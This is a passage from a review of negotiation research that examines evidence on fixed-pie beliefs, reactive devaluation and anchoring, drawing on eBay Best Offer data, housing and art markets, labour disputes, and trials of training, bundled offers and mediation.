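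The results also depend on whether researchers measure the total gain or the share of the possible gain. The earlier version used the share. Suppose two parties could gain 100 points by trading across four issues and 200 by trading across eight. If they capture 60% of the first amount and 45% of the second, their share falls, but their total gain rises from 60 points to 90. Adding issues can therefore be worthwhile even if negotiators handle them less well.

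None of these results measure what negotiators believed. Thompson and Hastie, by contrast, asked people directly about the other side's interests and could compare their answers with their profits. Warsitzka and colleagues' results would look the same if everybody assumed a fixed pie, or if nobody did and eight issues were too many to keep in mind. The second explanation better fits the decline beyond three issues, because a fixed-pie belief does not by itself imply that more issues lead to worse agreements.

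### Reactive devaluation

There appears to be no published meta-analysis of reactive devaluation. Petrowsky and colleagues list recent negotiation meta-analyses on unethical behaviour, gender differences and hard or soft bargaining strategies, but none on how a proposal's source affects the way people judge it.

An average of the existing results would be hard to interpret. The gap between Reagan's 90% and Gorbachev's 44% in the 1986 arms survey is about 1.3 standard deviations, by the same conversion as for impasses. The gap between Israeli and Palestinian authors in the 2022 study of a security plan was about a third of a standard deviation. The two studies differ in the conflict, the question and the decade, so the midpoint would not describe either result.

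Other studies asked people to rank two concessions, or compared opinions before and after a real announcement. Some of the founding experiments have no full published report from which to calculate an effect. A meta-analyst would also have to decide whether to use a neutral source or the reader's own side as the comparison. Even a precise average would mostly reflect ratings, because so few of these studies gave anyone an offer to accept or refuse.

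## Records of real bargaining

Nearly all of the pooled effects of first offers came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms. Market records instead cover people bargaining with their own money, many of whom have done it often, and a website can log millions of negotiations. But nobody assigns the opening prices at random, and the logs do not show the worst price each side would have accepted, so these records are better at showing whether a pattern exists outside the laboratory than at explaining it.

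### Bargaining on eBay

Since 2005, eBay has let sellers add a "Best Offer" button to a fixed-price listing. A buyer can then pay the asking price or propose a lower one. The seller has 48 hours to accept, decline or name another price, and at the time of the studies below each side could make up to three offers. This closely resembles Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, except that the two sides do not know each other's price limits.

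Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) released anonymised records of a year of these negotiations, starting in mid-2012, with their paper *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*. Their main sample covers 88 million listings and about 25 million exchanges of offers, involving 1.2 million sellers and 4.7 million buyers. The average asking price was $95. Buyers' opening offers averaged 61% of the asking price. The exchanges ended in a deal 45% of the time, at an average of 73% of the asking price.

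Some of the patterns fit bargaining theory well. Buyers of used goods who chose the slowest delivery paid about 7 percentage points less, relative to the product's usual price. Their choice suggests patience, though they may just have been frugal. The difference was not significant for new goods, which have a clearer market price.

Other patterns are harder to explain. The most common first bid was exactly half the asking price, and when sellers countered, they most often named the midpoint between that bid and their own price. Offers that split the difference were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than other offers close to the midpoint, including slightly more generous ones. In *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, Backus and Tadelis (2020) find this especially puzzling because the bargainers themselves choose the two numbers that determine the midpoint.

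This habit means that opening prices can affect settlements without changing anyone's judgement. A seller who asks $100 gets a bid of $50 and counters at $75. A seller who asks $120 for the same item gets a bid of $60 and counters at $90. If both buyers accept, the extra $20 in the asking price has raised the settlement by $15, even if it hasn't changed what either buyer thinks the item is worth. In that case, the opening price affects the settlement through a shared idea of a fair concession, not through selective accessibility or insufficient adjustment.

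### Low bids and the prices that follow

Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the first-offer conundrum*, used the eBay data to study how low a buyer should open. Lower opening bids were associated with lower sale prices, and the relationship was roughly linear. According to ESMT Berlin (2023), the risk of an impasse falls slightly as bids drop from 100% to 90% of the asking price, rises steadily as they drop to 20%, and then levels off. Weighing price against this risk, Schweinsberg and colleagues put the ideal opening bid at 80% of the asking price overall, with a range of 33% to 95% depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minds losing the deal.

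The risk of impasse also dips when a bid is a simple fraction of the asking price, so a buyer facing a $100 price has a better chance of a deal with $50 than with $51. *Deal or no deal?* (2023) reports that bids at exactly 50% of the asking price ended in impasse less often than bids at 49.9% or 50.1%. Bids that copied the ending of the seller's price, such as $30.13 on an item listed at $40.13, also ended in impasse less often. Differences in the goods are unlikely to explain such sharp dips, but buyers who choose simple fractions may differ from those who don't.

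Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Counteroffers*, analysed 26,454,176 negotiations from the same data, of which 11,772,313 ended in a sale. They treat the asking price as the first offer and the buyer's bid as a counteroffer, while Schweinsberg and colleagues call the same bid a first offer. Each extra percentage point of the asking price in the bid was associated with a sale price 0.80 points higher. Among buyers who got a deal on a $100 listing, those who bid $60 therefore paid about $8 less than those who bid $70. But by the paper's estimates, a bid 10 points lower was also associated with odds of a deal more than a third lower.

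The slope of 0.80 does not measure anchoring. The breakdown of offers in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* implies that in about seven of every ten deals, the seller accepted the buyer's first bid, so the price equals the bid by definition. A seller who will take anything above $55 sells for $60 to a buyer who bids $60 and for $70 to a buyer who bids $70, even though neither bid changes the lowest price the seller would accept. If bids had no relation to price in the remaining deals, the overall slope would still be about 0.7, provided that both groups of deals began with similar bids.

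Immediate acceptance also helps explain what Schweinsberg and colleagues call "buyer bias", the finding that sale prices are closer to the buyer's first bid than to the asking price. When a seller immediately accepts a first bid of $60 on a $100 listing, the sale price equals the bid. Buyer bias therefore does not mean that the bid influenced the seller's judgement more than the asking price influenced the buyer's.

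Expressing bids and prices as percentages of the asking price also links them. If two identical lamps are listed at $60 and $100, and each gets a bid of $45 and sells for $48, the first has a bid of 75% and a price of 80%, and the second has a bid of 45% and a price of 48%. The lower percentage bid goes with the lower percentage price, although both buyers bid and paid the same amounts.

Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, came closer to random assignment by acting as buyers. They made 3,586 offers to 200 eBay sellers for trading cards worth roughly $10 to $20, varying the offers from 10% to 90% of the asking price. Sellers accepted 1,550, rejected 644 and countered 1,392, and they were more likely to accept higher offers. Low bids therefore cause refusals, and stubborn sellers receiving more low bids does not fully explain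 the link in the market data.

Cotet and colleagues mainly studied how long sellers took to reply. In the existing eBay data, the median time to accept fell from two hours for bids at 20% of the asking price to 0.8 hours for bids at the full price. Most sellers (62%) had not set up automatic acceptance or rejection. The researchers conclude that sellers usually evaluate offers as they arrive instead of following a prepared plan. If so, many may have no firm reservation price when the bid comes in, which makes it easier for the bid to influence them.

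Researchers need to know reservation prices to tell which failed negotiations should have succeeded. Larsen and Freyberger (2021), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, used the eBay offers to estimate ranges for what buyers and sellers privately thought the goods were worth. For the median product, they estimate that 43% of negotiations end in an impasse even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The fully rational parties in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example lost a similar share, so this rate may not indicate a serious failure.

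IACM's *Two new large datasets on real-world negotiations, freely available for research* describes data on over 250,000 wholesale used-car transactions, including every offer and a secret reserve price. Researchers could use these data to compare opening offers from sellers with similar limits. A reserve price set before an auction may still differ from what the seller would accept after the bidding has shown how much demand there is.

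### Early and late offers

Teichmann and colleagues also looked at when buyers bid, which was on average 34 days after listing. Later bids went with fewer impasses and slightly lower prices. A month's delay corresponded to a price drop of roughly half a percentage point of the asking price. For early bids, the risk of impasse rose as soon as the bid went below the asking price, while later bids carried little risk until they fell below about 85% of it.

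The early group is hard to interpret. Teichmann and colleagues say they divided the bids at one standard deviation above and below the mean, but with a mean of 34 days and a standard deviation of 66, the lower boundary would fall about a month before the item was listed.

Items that have been listed for longer also differ from new listings. A lamp still unsold after two months may have a flaw visible in the photographs, and its owner may have become less hopeful. The results held when Teichmann and colleagues controlled for the number of bidders and photographs, but these are rough measures of an item's appeal. They also note that a late bidder may have only just found the listing, so the data do not show that waiting on purpose would help.

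In their follow-up experiment, 213 people in the United States and Britain imagined selling a bicycle listed at $160. A buyer offered either $120 or $80, and the offer arrived at a randomly assigned time, either ten minutes or two and a half weeks after the listing went up. The table shows the average answers.

| Seller's answer | $120 offer | $80 offer | Early offer | Late offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
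| Expected final price | $135.74 | $116.46 | $129.80 | $122.52 |
| Price named in reply | $141.44 | $130.94 | $141.04 | $131.44 |
| Most the buyer would pay | $135.77 | $110.75 | $126.32 | $120.35 |
| Expected risk of impasse | 34% | 59% | 52% | 41% |

The $40 difference between the offers moved the expected price by $19.28, an anchoring index of 48%. Fourteen sellers accepted a late offer immediately, and five accepted an early one. Sellers who received an $80 offer late had the lowest expected price, $111.48.

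Much of this could be sensible inference. Sellers who received the $80 offer thought the buyer's limit was $25 lower, and a low bid is some evidence of a low limit. A seller who hears from a buyer only after two and a half weeks has reason to think demand is weak. Teichmann and colleagues expected late buyers to seem less eager, but found no detectable difference. They did not measure whether sellers had become more anxious to sell, which is at least as plausible an explanation.

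The answers should also not stand in for real settlements. Sellers who received the $80 offer expected to agree on about $116, nearly $6 above the most they thought the buyer would pay. Nobody bargained, so the sellers never had to reconcile the two figures.

### What a round asking price means

Sellers on eBay disproportionately choose round asking prices, which appears to cost them money. Backus and colleagues studied round numbers as signals in 10.5 million listings of collectibles priced between $50 and $550, comparing exact multiples of $100 with nearby prices. A $100 listing attracted first bids about $5.40 lower than the nearby prices would predict and sold for about $5.60 less.

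Psychologists suggest that buyers may adjust in smaller steps from a precise price than from a round one. On this view, sellers who choose round prices are making a mistake.

But the round-priced items also sold sooner and more often. Items listed at $100 got their first offer 11 days earlier and sold two weeks earlier. Their chance of selling within 60 days was about 5 percentage points higher, when the chance for listings in general was about 20%. Some sellers may reasonably prefer this combination.

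For example, a precise price might give a seller a 20% chance of selling for $79, and a round one a 25% chance of selling for $74. A seller who values the item at $40 does better with the round price, with an expected gain of $8.50 rather than $7.80. A seller who values it at $65 does better with the precise price, with an expected gain of $2.80 rather than $2.25. Buyers can therefore learn something about a seller's limit from the choice of price, even if no seller is confused about numbers.

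Sellers' later behaviour supports this account. Those who listed at round prices were more likely to accept a bid of a given size and made lower counteroffers. Buyers seemed to know this. They clicked on round-priced listings more often and, at $100, $200 and $300, were less likely to pay the full price without haggling.

Lower quality could also explain some of these facts. If owners of scratched lamps tend to round their prices, buyers will bid less because of the scratches. To account for this, Backus and colleagues used British listings that American shoppers could also see. An item listed at £100 appeared in American search results at a converted dollar price, which was almost never round. Buyers in both countries saw the same photographs and description, so poor quality should have lowered both groups' bids.

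British buyers' bids still showed an extra drop at round pound prices. At £100 it was about £2.20, proportionally less than half the drop in the main comparison. Unseen differences in quality may account for the rest of that drop, or the test may understate the effect of rounding, because Americans could see the original price in pounds after they clicked on the item.

The signalling account explains more of the eBay evidence than a bias in how buyers adjust does, but psychologists also have an explanation for why precise prices attract fewer buyers. Lee and Loschelder report six studies with 1,580 people and an analysis of 11,203 real-estate records in which precise prices discouraged people from starting to negotiate. Participants thought someone who named a precise price would be inflexible. On eBay, that impression would be correct on average, so the psychological and economic accounts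 partly describe the same inference.

The two explanations differ more clearly when buyers bid above the asking price, as they often do for houses in a strong market. Leib, Köbis and colleagues, in *Precision in a Seller's Market*, found that in this situation round asking prices lead to higher counteroffers and selling prices than precise ones. Smaller mental steps would produce this result, since buyers who move in small steps stay closer to a precise asking price whether they go up or down. If a round price only signalled a willingness to settle for less, it should not attract higher bids.

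### Houses and paintings

Backus and colleagues also looked at home sales in Illinois between 1992 and 2002. Among homes listed by the same agent, those priced at a multiple of $50,000 sold for 0.15% less relative to the asking price, or about $600. There was no clear difference when homes were compared without regard to agent. The data did not include unsold homes or the time until an offer, so the researchers could not check whether sellers got anything in return for the lower price. The housing evidence for signalling is much weaker than the eBay evidence.

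It is hard to establish whether a higher asking price makes buyers pay more for the same house, because sellers also ask more for houses with advantages that databases often omit, such as better light or a quieter street. Economists have had more success studying another possible anchor, the property's previous sale price.

David Genesove and Christopher Mayer studied sales of flats in Boston during the 1990s, when many owners had bought near the top of the market. Owners facing a loss asked for more than owners of comparable flats did, by 25% to 35% of the gap between what they had paid and the expected selling price. Much of this difference disappeared by the time of sale, when they received an extra 3% to 18% of the gap. They also took longer to sell. Genesove and Mayer attribute the behaviour to loss aversion, which is hard to distinguish here from anchoring on the purchase price.

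An old price may also contain information about quality. A flat that once sold for more than expected for its size and location may be a better flat. In a 2009 study of art auctions, Alan Beggs and Kathryn Graddy tried to separate this information from anchoring. They used characteristics such as the artist and the size to estimate what each painting should have fetched at its previous sale and at its current one.

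Two paintings might each have a predicted price of $100,000 today, although one last sold for $120,000 in a boom and the other for $80,000 in a slump. Both earlier prices matched the predictions at the time, so the market explains the difference between them, and neither suggests hidden quality. If the first painting now sells for more than the second, the old price is probably influencing somebody. If a painting had instead sold for $120,000 when its predicted price was $100,000, a high price today would be weaker evidence of anchoring, because the earlier bidders may have seen something not recorded in the database.

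Beggs and Graddy found that past auction prices affected new ones. Their method depends on good predictions, and a high past price may reflect two unusually keen bidders rather than quality. Auctions also differ from negotiations because nobody makes a proposal that an opponent can answer. The study is evidence that old prices affect valuations in a market with a lot of money at stake, but it does not measure the effect of a first offer.

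### Strikes, lawsuits and peace talks

The eBay data cannot test the fixed-pie assumption, because Best Offer covers only the price. Negotiations over several issues do leave records. Backus and colleagues review economists' work on labour strikes, medical malpractice suits, trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and ransom negotiations with Mediterranean pirates. Economists have mainly used such records to study bargaining power, private information and conflicting expectations, all of which can cause delay or breakdown without either bias.

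If a patient suing for malpractice expects a 70% chance of winning $100,000 and the insurer thinks the chance is 40%, then, leaving legal costs aside, the patient will want at least $70,000 and the insurer will pay at most $40,000. They go to court because they disagree about the likely verdict. An observer who saw only the failed talks could mistakenly blame a fixed-pie assumption, or conclude that the patient had devalued the insurer's offer because of who made it.

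Labour disputes have provided better evidence for a different bias, the tendency to choose self-serving comparisons. Linda Babcock, Xianghong Wang and George Loewenstein asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. Each side tended to choose districts that helped its case, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. This does not show that either side misunderstood the other's priorities. A similar survey could test the fixed-pie assumption by asking each side to rank the issues and guess the other's ranking before they negotiate a real contract.

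Politicians regularly trade votes on issues that matter more to some of them than to others, so they can evidently discover that their interests are not always opposed. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the fixed-pie claim. However, voting records do not show trades that nobody proposed, and a failed bill may reflect party discipline or pressure from voters, so these records are a poor source for studying missed agreements.

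Reactive devaluation is even harder to identify in peace talks. People may reject an opponent's offer because they distrust its source, as reactive devaluation predicts, or because its terms are bad. The same offer rarely comes from two sources, so these explanations are hard to separate. Mediators sometimes present one side's idea as their own, but they may do this mainly in the most hostile disputes, so comparing those talks with others would be misleading. Even the Stanford survey taken before and after a real offer could not separate the effect of the offer's source from the effects of other events on campus.

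A rule change that affects only some negotiators can provide a better comparison. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not mobile users, attach messages to their offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, estimate that messages reduced the rate of breakdown by 14% among people who used them because of the change. The benefit took several weeks to appear, apparently because sellers had to learn what to write. Experienced sellers tended to be polite and to mention fees a buyer might not expect, so the messages may have helped by supplying facts, creating goodwill, or both.

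## Trials of training, experience and procedure

eBay's message feature changed how people bargained, but nobody designed it to correct a bias. Researchers have also tried to correct biases on purpose, by changing what negotiators know, how they prepare or what form their offers take. These trials are also evidence about causes. If people assume a fixed pie only because they know too little about the other side, telling them more should lead to better deals.

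That reasoning is limited because a remedy can work without changing the cause. A low counteroffer may bring a price down even if the seller's opening still affects what the buyer thinks the item is worth. A remedy can also correct a belief without improving the agreement, or the reverse.

Anchoring weakens when negotiators think about relevant facts, such as the other side's alternatives, and a counteroffer can partly offset it. Information about the other side's interests sometimes weakens the fixed-pie assumption, but changes in procedure have improved agreements more consistently. Researchers have hardly tested any remedy for reactive devaluation.

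### Answering one number with another

A buyer who is asked for $58 for a bicycle can counter with $42. In *Beyond the First Offer*, Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting (2023) tested whether a counteroffer works as a second anchor. In their first study, 190 Americans chose an opening price for a used car that typically sold for $6,500 to $7,500. A program replied with a counteroffer 5%, 20% or 50% away from that price, and participants then made another offer. The table shows the average change between their two offers, calculated from the reported averages, and their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

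| Distance of counteroffer | Buyers' increase | Sellers' reduction | Buyers' satisfaction | Sellers' satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $178 | $208 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 20% | $405 | $395 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 50% | $722 | $581 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Tougher counteroffers drew larger concessions, but the increase was small relative to the extra amount demanded. The toughest counteroffers to sellers were about $3,200 lower than the mildest, yet sellers came down only $373 further, or about 12 cents for each extra dollar demanded. Buyers conceded about 21 cents. Knowing the usual price of such a car probably helped both groups resist.

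In the second study, pairs negotiated the price of a pharmaceutical plant by exchanging offers online. The seller could get €17 million elsewhere, and the buyer could build a new plant for €25 million. The researchers assigned the first offers but let recipients choose their counteroffers. Average counteroffers did not differ detectably between ambitious and moderate openings, perhaps because the instructions gave recipients a firm alternative and several other prices to go by. The opening still affected the final price, so its effect may have come mainly through later concessions.

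Buyers who made lower counteroffers tended to get lower prices. After the mildest opening, each €1 million difference in the counteroffer corresponded to a difference of about €0.76 million in the price, compared with €0.45 million after a moderate opening and €0.35 million after the most ambitious one. Buyers chose their own counteroffers, so the link may partly reflect how determined they were.

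The final price also tended to be further from the first offer when the counteroffer was further from it. When buyers made the counteroffer, each extra €1 million between the two offers moved the final price about €0.45 million further from the first offer. If every pair had met halfway, the figure would have been €0.50 million, so the result could have occurred even if neither offer changed anyone's judgement.

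Lipp and colleagues expected a counteroffer to also protect the person making it, by drawing their attention away from the first offer and so reducing their concessions. They found no significant evidence of this, but the first mover did make larger concessions when the gap was wider. A counteroffer therefore seems to work by getting the other side to concede more, rather than by freeing its maker from the original anchor.

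It also has drawbacks. A gap €10 million wider was associated with satisfaction about half a point lower, on a five-point scale, for the person who made the counteroffer and 0.4 points lower for the other side. The main analysis left out impasses. Among pairs who followed their instructions, 7 of 40 negotiations failed after the most ambitious openings and 4 of 81 after the others, but these figures do not show how the risk of impasse depends on the counteroffer. Better evidence of that risk comes from eBay, where lower bids were associated with more impasses.

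The two classic theories of anchoring have conflicting implications for when to reply to an offer. Waiting should help if people adjust too little because they answer hastily, but an immediate reply should be better if a high price gradually brings supporting facts to mind. In *The Effect of Response Timing in Negotiations*, Teichmann (2025) had people play sellers in a face-to-face scenario. The buyer made either a generous or an ambitious counteroffer, early or a few minutes later.

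The buyer's delay in making a counteroffer had no direct effect on the price that sellers expected or the price they named in reply, though early counteroffers made sellers behave more competitively. Ambitious counteroffers lowered both prices but made the buyer seem less moral, especially when they came late. A late, generous counteroffer made the buyer seem more eager and a deal more likely.

These results concern how sellers interpret a delay and do not settle the argument between the theories. Teichmann fixed the buyer's counteroffer in advance, so the delay could not change how strongly the seller's opening offer affected it. A direct test would let buyers choose their own bids and vary how long they had to think.

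### Learning what the other side wants

Feedback is the most direct way to correct a false belief about someone's interests. *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation* (Thompson and DeHarpport, 1994) reports an experiment in which pairs completed four bargaining tasks. After each task, some participants received a full account of their opponent's interests, some learned only how well the opponent had done, and others learned nothing. Full feedback led to more accurate judgements and more integrative agreements in later tasks, but learning only how well the opponent had done improved neither.

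Negotiators may learn so little from a score because those who assume a fixed pie can still predict the other side's total correctly, as in the recruiter and candidate exercise, and so have no reason to doubt the assumption.

*The Effectiveness of Negotiation Training* (Movius, 2008) cites the same experiment as evidence that people failed to adjust even after full feedback. The experiment's own abstract, which is the better authority, reports the opposite. However, Movius also describes a later experiment by Janice Nadler, Leigh Thompson and Leaf Van Boven, which found that this kind of information can fail.

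Students in that experiment negotiated a salary and then a property development. Between the two negotiations, one group read a textbook page on integrative negotiation. A second group saw the other side's payoffs from the first task, a third read two short stories that both involved a trade-off, and a fourth watched actors reach the best possible agreement in the salary negotiation. A control group received no lesson.

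The group that watched the video achieved the highest joint gains in the second negotiation, though none of its members could give an insightful written account of the first negotiation. The group that read the two stories had the next highest gains, and the other two groups did no better than the control group. Students who had seen the other side's payoffs could describe its interests well, but this did not help them in the second negotiation.

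Knowing what a recruiter wants is little help in working out what a property developer wants, so a negotiator in a new situation needs a way to look for trades. The actors demonstrated one by telling each other which issues mattered most and least. The students may have copied this without being able to explain why it worked. In Thompson and DeHarpport's experiment, people received feedback after several tasks, so they had more chances to notice that priorities often differ.

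Comparing cases may help for a similar reason. Thompson, Dedre Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein gave management students case studies. Those who compared the cases were more likely to use the underlying principle in a later negotiation and reached better joint outcomes. Movius reports that studying cases one at a time has not improved later problem-solving. People tend to remember a case by its surface details, such as a shipping contract or a theatre. Comparing two cases with different details draws attention to what they share, here a trade between issues.

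These results suggest that negotiators miss trades for reasons besides a lack of facts about the other side. Some do not know how to look for a trade, or do not recognise a familiar kind of trade in a new setting.

### Having to justify how one negotiates

Negotiators may also have the right information but make too little effort to use it. *Unfixing the fixed pie* (De Dreu, Koole and Steinel, 2000) reports two experiments in which the researchers held some negotiators accountable for how they negotiated. In the first, accountability weakened fixed-pie beliefs during face-to-face talks and led to more integrative agreements. The second supported these results.

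The researchers held negotiators accountable to make them care more about being accurate. If that alone corrected their beliefs, the conversation must already have contained useful clues, and the fixed-pie assumption persists partly because negotiators don't make enough effort. But accountable negotiators may also have asked more questions, in which case they had more information as well as more reason to think about it.

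Accountability for results can have a different effect. A union leader who has to show members a victory may avoid any concession that looks weak, even if it is part of a good trade. *Effects of time pressure and accountability to constituents on negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) found that time pressure made people less competitive and more likely to agree when they negotiated only for themselves, but more competitive and more likely to reach an impasse when they represented constituents. Accountability has also made impasses more likely in coalition negotiations. An organisation that wants better trades should therefore ask its negotiators to explain what they learned about the other side as well as what they won.

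### Offers that bundle several issues

Negotiators can find a trade without first correcting their beliefs if they make offers that cover several issues at once. Suppose the candidate asks for 30 days of vacation and full moving expenses, a package worth 4,800 points to the candidate, and the recruiter refuses. The candidate can give up 800 points by either accepting 20 days with full moving expenses or keeping 30 days and accepting 90% of the expenses. The first package is worth 2,000 points to the recruiter and the second only 200.

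If the candidate proposes both, the recruiter will choose the first. The candidate has found a better deal without asking about the recruiter's priorities or revealing their own. A candidate who believes in a fixed pie can do this too, and may start to doubt that belief after seeing which package the recruiter prefers.

*Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) pooled 42 samples with 1,728 pairs or groups of negotiators. Frequent use of bundled offers, which combine several issues, correlated with higher joint gains (r = 0.31), while frequent use of single-issue offers correlated with lower ones (r = −0.23). Where researchers had counted the two kinds together, offers were unrelated to joint gains. Bundled offers were still linked to higher joint gains after controlling for how much information negotiators shared openly.

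These correlations do not establish that bundling causes the gains, because negotiators who have already spotted a trade need a bundled offer to propose it. A second study examined 48 pairs of Chinese managers and found that only bundles that traded the right issues against each other were associated with higher joint gains. However, early bundles without such a trade tended to lead to later bundles that included one, which suggests that negotiators learned from the exchange.

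In their third study, Yao and colleagues told 69 pairs of Chinese students either that their counterpart was honest (high trust) or that the counterpart's honesty was uncertain (low trust). Low-trust pairs bundled issues more often. Pairs that bundled more had a better understanding of priorities and higher joint gains, though this understanding accounted for only part of the link between bundling and gains. Average joint gains were almost identical in the two groups (4.65 with low trust and 4.66 with high trust), apparently because bundling made up for the disadvantages of distrust.

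The researchers randomised trust but not the type of offer, so the link between offer type and outcome is only a correlation. Two older experiments that Yao and colleagues cite tested this link by requiring some negotiators to settle one issue at a time and others to offer only packages. The second group did better. One likely reason is that negotiators can no longer trade an issue they have already settled. These experiments are strong evidence that the order of discussion can cause poor agreements even when negotiators' beliefs do not differ at the start.

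### Whether training lasts

People who have just taken a course often feel they have improved. Movius describes a group of executives who were very confident that they had learned new skills from a full-day seminar. At the end of the day, 90% of them still missed possible gains in a scored exercise, and the group did no better than it had in the morning.

Practice alone can help or hurt negotiators. Thompson found that people who repeatedly negotiated over several issues reached more integrative agreements over time, much as traders did in the refrigerator market. But people who began with a purely distributive task did worse on later integrative ones. They may have learned from the first task that one side's gain is the other's loss, which was true of that task but not of the later ones.

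People's goals during practice also affect their results. In a 2004 experiment by Yoella Bereby-Meyer and colleagues, forty teams of three traded in a simulated market. The researchers told some teams to improve their skills, discuss mistakes openly and accept criticism, and told others to earn as much as possible. All the teams improved, but those with the learning instructions made the highest total profits. The extra time for discussion does not explain the difference, because teams that had the same time but tried to maximise profit made less.

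Few researchers have followed trainees for long. Marilyn Gist and colleagues gave students four hours of salary negotiation training and tested them again about six weeks later. Students who were more confident of their ability won higher salaries. Because every student received the training, the experiment cannot show how much of the training's effect remained. Also, most of the tactics taught were for winning concessions, not for finding trades.

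Peter Coleman and Ying Ying Joanne Lim compared 64 employed graduate students who took a 20-hour course in conflict resolution with 42 who did not. People who knew the students well rated their behaviour. Four weeks after the first ratings, the trained students had fewer negative feelings about conflict, and their raters reported more cooperative behaviour. Attitudes changed more than behaviour. The course took three weekends, so the second ratings probably came soon after it ended. Coleman and Lim did not score any agreements.

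Evidence from companies is mixed. Forty salespeople thought a course had greatly improved their skills, but their trainer and supervisors found that the salespeople could not use those skills with real or simulated customers. They needed six months of intensive follow-up before their behaviour changed much. At the computer company Dell, a $699 course had an estimated return of 525%, based on a comparison with untrained staff. The course taught other sales tactics as well as methods for finding joint gains, so some of the extra revenue may have come at customers' expense.

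Movius found no other study that measured how negotiation training affected a company's results, and none that compared training in joint gains with training in hard-bargaining tactics. The evidence he reviewed shows that people apply some lessons to another exercise on the same day, but not that those who have learned to find trades still find more of them months later.

### Remedies for reactive devaluation

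Ross suggested four ways to make recipients less likely to devalue a concession because an opponent offered it. The first is to ask recipients what they want before offering anything. An offer that gives them what they asked for is less likely to look like something the opponent was happy to give away. They may also find it awkward to dismiss a concession they have already said they value.

The closest test is the student loan experiment by Curhan and colleagues. Similar preparation affected agreement rates in that experiment, though not necessarily by changing reactive devaluation. The person who answers also risks having to give up more in exchange for the concession.

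Second, Ross suggests offering a menu of concessions and letting the other side choose. If Stanford had let students choose between the two divestment plans, they could not have inferred from the university's choice which plan was the smaller concession, and neither plan would have gained appeal from being withheld.

Menus may not always help. Guthrie (2003) argues in *Panacea or Pandora's Box?* that having several options has drawbacks, including "option devaluation", in which each option seems less attractive because people compare it with the others. A student who sees both plans may notice that one is slow and the other is narrow, and be disappointed with both.

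In experiments on first offers, Geoffrey Leonardelli and colleagues tested a kind of menu, in which a negotiator opens with several packages at once. According to Yao and colleagues, this anchored the negotiation more strongly than opening with one package, but the effects on joint gains were mixed. A menu may therefore help the person who offers it without necessarily leading the recipient to value a concession fairly.

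Ross's third idea is for negotiators to explain why they are making a concession. A tenant has less reason to look for a trap in the lease if she knows the landlord is lowering the rent because the flat next door is empty. This should work best when the recipient can check the reason, because an opponent with a hidden motive can also invent a harmless one. The original experiments varied who made a proposal but not the explanation given for it, so they provide no evidence on this remedy.

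The fourth suggestion, using a mediator, has some indirect support. In the 1986 arms survey, far more people found the plan favourable or even-handed when they thought it came from neutral analysts than when they thought it came from Gorbachev. But those people never wondered whether the analysts were passing on a Soviet idea. Parties in mediation often wonder whether a proposal came from the other side, and they may then devalue it. A mediator can also ask each side privately whether it would accept a proposal and announce the answers only if both say yes, so that neither side can think less of the deal because the other has accepted it.

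A different approach is to give people a reason to want the other side to be satisfied, since an agreement is worth little if the other side will not carry it out. In spring 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a peace plan negotiated by unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations. They asked each person to imagine that polls showed most Israelis supporting the plan, that polls showed most opposing it, or that there was no information about Israeli opinion. They did the same for Palestinian opinion.

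On average, information about Palestinian opinion had no detectable effect on whether respondents thought the plan was good for Israel or would vote for it. Someone who assumes a fixed pie should like the plan less after hearing that Palestinians support it. Respondents thought the two sides were more likely to carry out the plan when the polls matched, meaning that both majorities supported it, both opposed it or there was no information about either. When the polls matched, 55% said they would vote for the plan, compared with 46% when they did not. Even when majorities on both sides opposed the plan, 52% said they would vote for it.

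The nine-point difference in votes could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The imagined polls were also not very convincing, which may be why Palestinian opinion seemed to have no effect. On a seven-point scale, respondents' belief that most Palestinians supported the plan was only half a point higher when the poll showed support than when it showed opposition.

People who thought the plan was workable were more likely to vote for it, and their belief that it was workable statistically accounted for the effect of matching polls. But people who already like a plan may also be more optimistic about carrying it out. The interviewers asked every respondent whether the plan would be carried out successfully before asking how they would vote, so there was no comparison group to show whether thinking about implementation changes votes. A trial could ask only half the respondents that question before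 the vote, then compare the two groups' votes.
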